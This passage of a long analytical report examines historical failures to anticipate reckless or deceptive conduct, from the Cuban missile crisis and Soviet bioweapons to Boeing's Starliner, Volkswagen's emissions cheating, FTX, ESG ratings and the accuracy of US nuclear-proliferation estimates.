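It is also unclear whether Khrushchev's gamble failed. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a deal that Holland explains remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. Khrushchev had taken an appalling risk of nuclear war and had to retreat in public, but Castro's government survived, which the American analysts thought was Khrushchev's aim.

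The board was also wrong about past Soviet practice. According to *Operation Fürstenberg*, a translated 2000 *Der Spiegel* article, the Soviets had secretly moved nuclear missiles into East Germany in 1959 without telling the East German army. In January 1959, a West German agent reported a Soviet unit unloading "very large bombs" from a train. Putting missiles in Cuba was much riskier, but the board's account of Soviet practice omitted the closest precedent.

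On 10 September, the White House made the missiles harder to find by replacing a long U-2 flight over Cuba with four that kept to the coast or crossed small parts of the island. Kennedy's advisers feared losing a plane. Holland shows that the change left western Cuba unphotographed for more than a month, although recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September. The CIA's acting director protested on the 19th. The analysts had fair grounds for thinking missiles unlikely, but the estimate they issued that day weakened his case because it gave the White House little reason to risk a plane.

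### Biological weapons after 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them, the Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had by then already approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and some of the plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of an order.

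Each superpower misjudged the other. The United States relied on the Soviet Union as a partner while the Soviets were cheating, and the Soviet Union told its weapons scientists to keep up with an American programme that no longer existed.

The Americans knew they were taking a chance. The British draft had provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out. Cross (2021) writes that American officials doubted the Soviets would ever accept inspectors, and that the chief American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". Nixon's government also thought germ weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so Soviet cheating did not seem to matter much, and the Americans saw little need to forecast whether the Soviets would comply.

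They then learned very little for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* states that the United States had monitored the programme for decades. That may be true, but the monitoring evidently did not produce proof.

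The best clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviets blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. When he was able to investigate in Russia in the early 1990s, his team showed that the spores had come from the military site. The director of a Soviet weapons institute had defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though he knew about it, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

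The Soviet mistake is harder to pin down because the archives are closed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the scientists from secret laboratories whom he and Leitenberg interviewed had been told at KGB briefings that the Americans were still making biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Anyone determined to believe in an American programme could suppose that it had moved to universities and private companies, which no tour could disprove. Similarly, a lack of evidence could not persuade General Groves that Germany had no bomb.

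The United States had also lied to the Soviets about this. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information, including, after November 1969, the claim that a secret American programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

It is uncertain whether the lie did any harm. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the lie "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded, from his interviews with former officials and scientists, that the lie did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the lie influenced what the programme worked on but not whether it went ahead.

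Zilinskas puts more weight on ambition within the Soviet Union. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetics, a field that Stalin's favourite agronomist had ruined. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had to defend his work against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The supposed American threat helped both men make their case. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had ended their own biological weapons programme, though they may not have told others.

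Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* says the Soviets cheated at least partly because they assumed the Americans would, a mistake it calls the "bioweapons gap". Some Soviets probably did believe this, but a false alarm can also spread because it is useful to the people who repeat it. Correcting the mistake would not have removed those people's reasons for wanting a bioweapons programme.

### Egypt's attack on Israel

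By 1973 Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula for six years. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force. It also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It rested on good evidence. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and secret documents from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser, showed that Egyptian leaders had thought this way for some time.

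In the autumn of 1972, President Anwar Sadat gave up waiting for the new weapons. He planned a limited war in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of Sinai protected by anti-aircraft missiles, and so force Israel and the United States to negotiate. This plan did not require Egypt to defeat the Israeli air force. The Concept still described fairly well when Egypt could hope to win a full-scale war, but Sadat no longer intended to fight one.

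An earlier alarm had strengthened the theory. In the spring of 1973, reports of a coming attack led David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, to put the army on a costly alert. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, so people trusted Zeira's judgment more.

The warnings in the autumn were better. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. In early October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's southern command, wrote two papers arguing that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for an invasion. His superior did not pass them on. The Soviets then began flying their advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October Zeira's analysts described the Egyptian preparations in detail but still rated the chance of an attack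 as low. That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him war would begin the next day.

Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October, before Israel had called up most of its reserves. More than 2,500 Israelis and many more Egyptians and Syrians died in the war. An Israeli commission of inquiry blamed the analysts' attachment to the Concept and recommended dismissing Zeira.

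American analysts also failed to predict the attack. The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest at the end of May, when it judged that war by the autumn was more likely than not if diplomacy made no progress. Months later, the CIA still thought the Egyptian preparations were an exercise.

Kent's excuse does not apply to this case. Sadat lost ground in the later fighting, but the war led to negotiations, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered all of Sinai except the small coastal strip of Taba, which Israel returned in 1989. Egyptians saw the attack as an attempt to take back their own land, but it was still a grave escalation. Israeli analysts failed to foresee it because they assumed Egypt would fight only if it could win on the battlefield.

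### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea and started a war in eastern Ukraine in 2014. In the spring of 2021 it massed about 100,000 troops near the border, then withdrew some of them. When it began a second build-up that autumn, American intelligence agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin was planning a full invasion, and in early November President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn against an invasion. On 3 December American officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. On 19 January 2022 Biden said his guess was that Putin would "move in", and on 18 February he said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

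Britain agreed with the Americans, but France and Germany were doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that his country's intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion started and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained on 28 January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. He was trying to protect the economy, so his public statements may not show what he believed.

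Outside government, opinion was divided. Around the turn of the year, the Teaching, Research and International Policy project asked American scholars of international relations whether Russia would use force against more of Ukraine within the next year. A little over half said yes, and the rest said no or did not know. The poll did not measure how likely each respondent thought an invasion was. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the probability of future events, the combined forecast was about 50 per cent in late January and did not rise well above that until February. Someone who gave a 50 per cent chance would have scored no better than a person who knew nothing, but would have had more reason to prepare than someone who accepted the French view.

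The doubters had plenty of evidence that Russia might invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites had photographed the troops, and by late January American officials were reporting that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, which an army has less reason to do for an exercise or a bluff. But many Europeans discounted American intelligence because of the false alarm over Iraq. The build-up the previous spring had also ended without an invasion, so the second one looked like another attempt to extract concessions.

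The French analysts were right that the war would do Russia terrible harm, but they assumed that Putin saw this too and wrongly concluded that he would not start it. He seems to have expected a quick victory. Many American officials judged Russia's intentions correctly but overestimated what its army could do. They shared Putin's low opinion of Ukraine's defences and thought Kyiv might fall within days.

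### One's own government

Governments also fail to foresee their own reckless acts, as the United States did in 1941. It had entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. In 1930 it signed a treaty requiring submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship, unless it resisted or refused to stop. Britain and Japan also signed, and Germany later accepted the same rule. As late as September 1941, President Roosevelt condemned German submarine attacks as piracy.

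On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost in the war. The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that naval planners had been preparing for unrestricted warfare before the attack. Japan's attack on American warships justified going to war, but it did not release the United States from the rule protecting the crews of merchant ships.

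The navy had a serious argument for the order, because a submarine that surfaces to give a warning is easy to sink and a merchant ship with a radio can call for help. The Germans had used the same argument. Admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed to the Nuremberg tribunal that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day. The judges, who also had evidence of similar British orders, found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not increase his sentence for it.

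A forecaster in 1940 could have used the base rate to predict that the United States would abandon restraint in submarine warfare. Germany had done so in both world wars, and Britain had ordered its submarines to sink ships on sight in some waters. Any navy trying to cut off an island country's supplies would be tempted to do the same. But hardly anyone in Washington had the job of making such a forecast. Abbot Smith's account of how American analysts worked begins with what foreign countries could do to the United States, and an intelligence service that assessed its own president's likely misconduct would soon be in trouble. The officers who knew about the submarine plans would also carry them out, and they saw them as preparations, not as evidence about their country's character.

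Analysts who leave out their own government's behaviour will misread an adversary that is reacting to it, and secrecy makes this worse. The September 1962 estimate described an American attempt to overthrow Castro as something the Cubans and Soviets "conceive to be a danger", while the Kennedy administration was running Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign to overthrow him. Holland thinks Mongoose played a significant part in causing the crisis, though the American public did not learn of the operation until the 1970s. In another case, the CIA did not know for more than a year that other parts of the US government were telling the Soviets about an imaginary germ weapons programme.

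### What the misses have in common

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists four conditions that contribute to surprise: deception by the attacker, a belief that the event cannot happen, preoccupied leaders, and organisations that fail to pass information on. The Soviets, the Egyptians and the Russians all used deception, but it only partly explains why they surprised analysts. Russia's claim to be holding exercises did not fool the Americans in 2022, and Israeli analysts described the Egyptian preparations accurately before dismissing them.

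In Cuba, Sinai and Ukraine, the analysts reasoned that the actor would not go ahead because the act would do him more harm than good. They were often right about the harm, but Khrushchev wanted to protect an ally, Sadat wanted negotiations more than a victory, and Putin expected an easy war. The Americans reasoned similarly, though more loosely, about biological weapons. They saw little use in them and assumed the Soviets would too.

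The cases differ most in how much anyone could have known. The board had almost nothing pointing to offensive missiles on 19 September 1962, and the Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for seventeen years after the treaty. The Israelis in 1973 and the Europeans in 2022 could see the armies. Better intelligence might have prevented the first two misses, but avoiding the last two required analysts who would give up a theory when the evidence contradicted it. The dissenters also differed widely in rank. McCone ran the CIA, while Siman-Tov was a lieutenant whose papers got no further than his superior.

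Analysts still have reason to rely on an adversary's past caution. Robert Johnson correctly forecast that China would be careful with its bomb, and he argued from China's past behaviour much as Kent's board had argued from the Soviet Union's. Kent said that hundreds of his agency's estimates had been right, including many bold ones, though he did not publish a count.

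## When did regulators and investors trust the wrong company?

Regulators and investors have an advantage over intelligence analysts, because a company will usually let them in and show them test results or accounts. How closely they look depends partly on how much they trust the company. NASA hired two companies to do the same job, which was close to an experiment on how trust affects scrutiny.

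### Boeing and SpaceX

NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011 and then had to buy seats on Russian capsules to get astronauts to the International Space Station. In September 2014 it awarded contracts to two American companies to build replacements, giving Boeing $4.2 billion for a capsule called Starliner and SpaceX $2.6 billion for one called Crew Dragon. Boeing had worked on the shuttle and the station. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, had carried cargo to the station since 2012 but had never flown a person.

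Most people thought Boeing was the safer bet. SpaceNews reported that NASA's evaluators scored Boeing's proposal 913 out of 1,000 and SpaceX's 849, and gave Boeing the top grade for past performance. William Gerstenmaier, the official who made the choice, wrote that Boeing's record made him more confident it would finish on time, and he doubted that SpaceX would meet its own date. A news report summarised in Slashdot's *SpaceX and Boeing Battle For US Manned Spaceflight Contracts* called Boeing "the safe choice" and SpaceX "the exciting choice". Gizmodo, citing a book by the journalist Eric Berger, reported that NASA considered hiring Boeing alone. But Xataka On's *The Astronauts Stranded in Space Can Now Breathe* reports that NASA's safety chief found Boeing's offer unsatisfactory because the company would not test its escape system in flight.

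SpaceX's plan to fuel its rocket with astronauts already on board worried NASA's advisers for years. The company wanted to fuel late because the rocket uses super-chilled oxygen, which warms up if it sits in the tank. Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who chaired a NASA advisory committee, raised the issue in December 2015 in *Letter From Tom Stafford to NASA Regarding Crewed SpaceX Falcon 9 Fueling*, which became public the next year. In September 2016 a SpaceX rocket blew up on the pad during fuelling, destroying a satellite. Four months later NASA's safety panel urged the agency to scrutinise the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA safety advisory group raises concerns about SpaceX rocket fueling process* (2017).

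Musk smoked marijuana on a podcast in September 2018, and two months later NASA confirmed that it would review the safety culture of both SpaceX and Boeing. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that the podcast had prompted the review, but according to *NASA Chief* (Reisinger, 2018), NASA was already considering it. The Post later reported that NASA interviewed SpaceX's staff at length and gave Boeing a lighter review.

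Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on 20 December 2019. The capsule had read the time from its rocket too early, so its clock was wrong. Within minutes of separating from the rocket, it wasted so much propellant that it could not reach the space station. Boeing's engineers hurriedly searched the rest of the software and found another error, which they fixed before the landing. That error would have fired the wrong thrusters before re-entry and might have made the capsule collide with the section it discards. "We could have lost a spacecraft -- twice," BloombergQuint quoted Doug Loverro, then a senior NASA official, as saying. Boeing had tested the software in segments. A continuous test from launch to docking would have taken more than a day, but it would probably have exposed the clock error.

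In July 2020, NASA officials explained how the agency had missed some problems in Boeing's software. The New York Times' *Scrutinizing SpaceX, NASA Overlooked Some Boeing Software Problems* (2020) quotes Steve Stich, who managed the programme, as saying that NASA was "a little more used to the Boeing process" from the shuttle and the station. He said it may have had "a few more people" looking at SpaceX, whose way of developing software was unusual. His colleague Kathy Lueders added that, to reduce bureaucracy, NASA had not asked either company for a high-level plan for assembling and testing its systems. As a result, it did not fully understand how Boeing checked its software.

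SpaceX had its own failures, including a capsule that exploded in a ground test in April 2019, and both companies missed their original 2017 target. But SpaceX delivered two astronauts to the station on 31 May 2020. By late September 2026 it was about to launch its 14th crew for NASA, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

Starliner first carried people on 5 June 2024, after a second uncrewed flight in 2022. As it approached the station with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control of the capsule's movement. According to *We failed them* in The Space Review, controllers recovered four of the thrusters and Starliner docked. NASA later judged the capsule unsafe for the astronauts and brought it back empty. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for eight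 to 14 days, came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

NASA did not classify Boeing's Starliner crew flight test as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. Investigators, whose report NASA released the same day, blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, and bad leadership and culture. The propulsion system had been operating outside the limits for which Boeing had qualified it, and NASA's wish to keep two providers had influenced discussions of risk (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the agency's own decisions the "most troubling" failures (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). He also explained that the classification was based on the cost of the failure and what could have happened if Starliner had not docked, and did not mean the flight was comparable to the loss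 of the two shuttles.

Boeing's defenders might be wary of Isaacman's judgment because he had flown on Crew Dragon twice as a private astronaut, but NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, came to much the same view in June 2026. According to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the agency was "initially overconfident in Boeing" because of the company's long experience and its use of previously flown parts. NASA accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules and did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, reports that Starliner's next flight, in January 2027, will carry only cargo.

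The clock was set wrong by mistake, but putting a crew on thrusters that were operating beyond their tested limits was closer to reckless. NASA shares responsibility because it approved the flight.

### Did scrutiny make SpaceX safe?

SpaceX may have flown safely because NASA watched it so closely. If so, the people who worried about SpaceX in 2014 could have been right about how it would have behaved unsupervised, and their warnings helped prevent the accident they feared. Some evidence for this comes from a commenter on Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, who recounts a 2019 interview in which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said NASA had required safety improvements to the rocket's helium tanks and engines. Zimmerman argues that NASA gave both companies the same freedom and only Boeing misused it, but he leaves out the extra attention Stich admitted giving SpaceX.

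SpaceX's willingness to take risks was also real. In December 2020 it launched a prototype of Starship, its next rocket, without showing that the flight met the safety conditions of its licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, found that the company had broken the rules.

Scrutiny doesn't fully explain the difference between the capsules, though. After the 2019 flight, NASA assigned more staff to Boeing's software, as BNN Bloomberg reported, but in 2024 the propulsion system failed instead. NASA's investigators found that it had always lacked a required backup for the manoeuvre that brings the capsule home, and nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch. SpaceX kept the fuelling method that had worried the advisers most. NASA approved it in 2018 after a long review, and it has not injured an astronaut.

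SpaceX's clean record is also short. The inspector general counted 12 completed crewed missions by June 2026, and a capsule with a 1-in-50 chance of killing its crew on each flight would still have a 78 per cent chance of completing 12 without a death. The case is therefore much better evidence that NASA's trust in Boeing weakened its checks on the company than that SpaceX is more careful than Boeing.

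### The 737 MAX

Regulators trusted Boeing's airliner business in the same way. The FAA, which also certifies aircraft, lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Boeing's employees did most of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The arrangement had a good reputation because American airlines had not had a major fatal crash since 2009. On 5 October 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate even more, which Boeing had lobbied for.

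A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 24 days later. A system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development but still allowed it to act on a single sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. After the crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to 346.

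In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 Max. A jury later acquitted one of them. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 survey in which 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees who did the FAA's work reported undue pressure. The 737 Max crashes led to closer scrutiny of Boeing's Starliner capsule too, but only after the capsule's first flight had gone wrong, according to Joy (2020) in *Boeing's Starliner under extra scrutiny in wake of 737 Max crashes*.

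### Volkswagen

On 10 September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which many investors used to find responsible companies, ranked Volkswagen first among the world's carmakers. A week earlier Volkswagen had privately admitted to American regulators that its diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests. The software detected when a car was in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

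The Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public on 18 September, and the index removed Volkswagen in early October. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had been selling cars with the software in the United States since 2008, while advertising "clean diesel".

The people who exposed Volkswagen had at first trusted it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars built to strict American standards were clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars around with measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers published the results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming them on technical faults. Assessors for the Dow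 Jones Sustainability Index relied heavily on a questionnaire that companies filled in about themselves, which was unlikely to reveal a secret Volkswagen was also keeping from the government.

### FTX

In 2019 Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and stored cryptocurrencies. He presented himself as the responsible executive in a disreputable industry, asked for regulation, and promised to give away nearly all his money. When he testified to a congressional committee in December 2021, one member thanked him for explaining the exchange's extensive safeguards. In the summer of 2022 *Fortune* asked on its cover whether he was the next Warren Buffett.

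By then, a special exemption in FTX's software had for years let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, withdraw more money than it had deposited. The extra money belonged to FTX's customers. A news site published details of Alameda's weak balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but about $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its new chief executive, John Ray, who had handled the energy company Enron's bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The administrators later recovered enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts on the day FTX failed.

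Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX before investing, and still lost $275 million. Outsiders depended on the documents FTX chose to show them, and FTX's directors could not have told them much, because Bankman-Fried kept control of the company.

Many people in the industry distrusted Binance, the largest exchange, more than its rival FTX. They were right to be suspicious, since Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. But prosecutors did not accuse it of taking its customers' deposits, and it paid out a wave of withdrawals after FTX collapsed. An investor who compared only the two exchanges' reputations could easily have chosen FTX, which was stealing from its customers.

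### Do responsibility ratings predict misconduct?

Famous cases like these can't show how often a good reputation misleads. Researchers have tested this on larger samples using formal ratings, especially ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters.

Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2009) studied 588 large American companies in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* They used scores from KLD, then the most widely used rater, which listed each company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately. KLD based its concerns largely on past fines and emissions, and companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules. The strengths, which came from things like recycling programmes and cleaner products, did not predict pollution or violations.

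In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (2022), Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 that did not, from 2010 to 2018. Among funds run by the same manager in the same year, the ESG funds held companies with worse records of obeying labour and environmental laws. These companies tended to have better ESG scores, but the scores rose with the amount a company voluntarily disclosed and had little relation to its compliance. Safety ratings of AI companies, which also draw on what companies publish, could have the same weakness.

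Some evidence is more encouraging. *Is Earnings Quality Associated with Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2012), by Yongtae Kim, Myung Seok Park and Benson Wier, found that American companies with better KLD scores between 1991 and 2009 manipulated their reported profits less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was also less likely to take action against their executives over their accounts. A good rating may therefore indicate honest accounting, even if it indicates little about pollution or compliance with labour law.

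The raters also disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found that the correlation between any two averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. They traced most of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing in different ways. If two raters give a company opposite grades, at most one can be a good guide to its conduct.

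Researchers can only count misconduct that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much goes undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had to find new auditors in 2002 after the firm collapsed. The new auditors, investors and journalists examined these companies unusually closely. More old frauds came to light among them than among other companies, although Andersen's clients had not previously seemed more dishonest. If this scrutiny exposed every fraud, dividing the other companies' rate of exposed fraud by the rate among Andersen's clients gives the share normally detected, about a third. Some frauds presumably escaped the scrutiny, so the true share is probably lower. The paper concludes that about 10 per cent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year,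 with a margin of error from 7 to 14 per cent.

This makes the encouraging accounting result harder to interpret. Companies with high scores may commit less fraud, or the SEC may look at them less often. In 2015, Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich found that companies with better responsibility scores paid smaller fines for foreign bribery. They attributed the difference to prosecutors going easier on companies with a good image.

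### How a good reputation weakens the checks

Regulators don't have enough inspectors, so it makes sense to send more to the companies that seem riskiest. But they go wrong when they use the inspectors' findings to judge which company is riskier. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 projects by a trusted company and 100 by a distrusted one, and each company has taken a dangerous shortcut on 20 of its projects. Thorough checks catch 80 per cent of shortcuts and light checks catch 20 per cent.

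| | Shortcuts taken | Caught | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted company, light checks** | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| **Distrusted company, thorough checks** | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The two companies are equally careless, but the distrusted one looks four times worse in the inspection records. The regulator concludes that it was right and sends even fewer inspectors to the trusted company, which has four times as many dangerous projects in use. With checks this uneven, the trusted company's finished products would be safer only if it took fewer than five shortcuts per 100 projects, compared with its rival's 20.

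So far neither company has changed its behaviour, but managers notice which documents nobody reads and will be tempted to cut corners on those when a deadline is close. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007), by Paul Povel, Rajdeep Singh and Andrew Winton, models this for investors. In the model, checking a company is costly, so investors who already expect it to be good don't bother, and a bad company can get their money by faking its results. Fraud is therefore most common when investors are fairly optimistic. When they are pessimistic they check more, and when they are extremely optimistic they fund bad companies anyway, so there is less need to lie. Tracy Yue Wang, Winton and Xiaoyun Yu found the same pattern in 2010 among American companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

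The model fits FTX and possibly Volkswagen better than Starliner. Nobody has shown that Boeing's engineers tested the capsule less because they knew NASA was busy with SpaceX. Light checks can do harm even when nobody is taking advantage of them, because they miss honest mistakes.

People usually discover the shortcut through something the company and its usual inspectors do not control, such as a crash or a road test someone else paid for. By then it may be in millions of cars. Regulators then tighten their checks, sometimes only temporarily. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing's employees issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let them issue some again.

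## How often have such forecasts been right?

Most intelligence organisations do not track how often their forecasts come true, as Mandel and Irwin point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). One American analyst tried to score the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, and found it impossible. In the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, he estimates that scoring nearly twenty years of them would require checking at least 25,000 judgments.

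Researchers have checked the accuracy of such forecasts by choosing narrower questions, above all which countries would try to build nuclear weapons. Trying to build them was not always reckless, since most countries had not promised to abstain before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But predicting who would try takes the same skill as predicting who will be reckless. Forecasters have to pick a few countries out of a long list, and historians can eventually check whether they chose correctly.

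### Which countries would seek the bomb

The American agencies began writing regular estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries in 1957. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, compared the judgments in seven estimates issued between 1957 and 1966 with what each country turned out to be doing. Some judgments were about what a government intended at the time, and others were about what it would do later, usually within ten years. Miller set aside 54 judgments that were too vague to score because they used words like "might" or "could". Of the other 199, 156 (78 per cent) were right.

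That average covers two periods with very different accuracy. According to the figures in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the agencies got 21 of 43 judgments right (49 per cent) in 1957 and 1958, and 135 of 156 (87 per cent) from 1960 to 1966. Always answering that the country was not seeking nuclear weapons would have been right 58 per cent of the time in the early years and 64 per cent in the later ones, so the agencies did worse than that simple rule at first and far better from 1960.

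The appendix also shows how well the agencies were calibrated. The table groups their forecasts by stated probability and leaves out four between 45 and 60 per cent.

| Probability given | Forecasts, 1957–58 | Came true | Forecasts, 1960–66 | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0–10%** | 1 | 0% | 46 | 7% |
| **20–25%** | 4 | 0% | 28 | 21% |
| **75%** | 17 | 35% | 33 | 76% |
| **95%** | 5 | 80% | 11 | 82% |
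| **100%** | 14 | 43% | 31 | 94% |

The agencies were well calibrated from 1960, but in 1957 and 1958 they made 14 forecasts as if they were certain, and only six came true. Each of the eight failures adds a squared error of 1, the largest possible, and together they make up half the total error for those two years. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, was about 0.38 for 1957–58 and 0.12 for 1960–66. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25.

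With only fourteen forecasts, the agencies' true success rate when they felt certain could have been anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. That range assumes the forecasts were independent, but the same analysts were judging similar countries on similar evidence, so the uncertainty is greater.

Of the 22 errors in 1957 and 1958, 18 were false alarms. The agencies wrongly suspected seven countries at least twice each: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Sweden was neutral but friendly, and the other six were American allies. The suspicions had some basis, but any analyst who was certain that these countries would build nuclear weapons had mistaken interest for a decision. Sweden studied how to build a bomb but never decided to build one. In 1957 and 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to work on nuclear weapons together,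 but Charles de Gaulle cancelled the plan after he came to power in France.

### Why the estimates improved

Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. According to an internal review of the 1958 estimate, American officials abroad were not reporting enough about the politics behind nuclear decisions. The State Department then asked its embassies to find out more (Schneider 2020, *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation*).

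The estimates improved most for the countries that the agencies had picked out as intelligence targets in 1958, as one would expect if this is what helped. For those targets, the agencies' Brier score was 0.520 in 1957–58, more than twice as bad as the 0.243 they would have scored by giving the base rate every time. In 1960–66 they scored 0.065, against 0.230 for the base rate. The base rate is a demanding standard because nobody knew at the time how many of the countries were seeking weapons. After Miller adjusted for differences between countries, the share of correct judgments rose by 70 percentage points for the targets and by 14 points for other countries, though the smaller rise could have been chance.

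This is good evidence of learning, though it doesn't prove that the extra reporting was responsible. The targets started with the worst scores, so they had the most room to improve. An analyst could also have noticed by 1960 that Canada and Belgium had not started a weapons programme, and corrected the forecast without help from an embassy.

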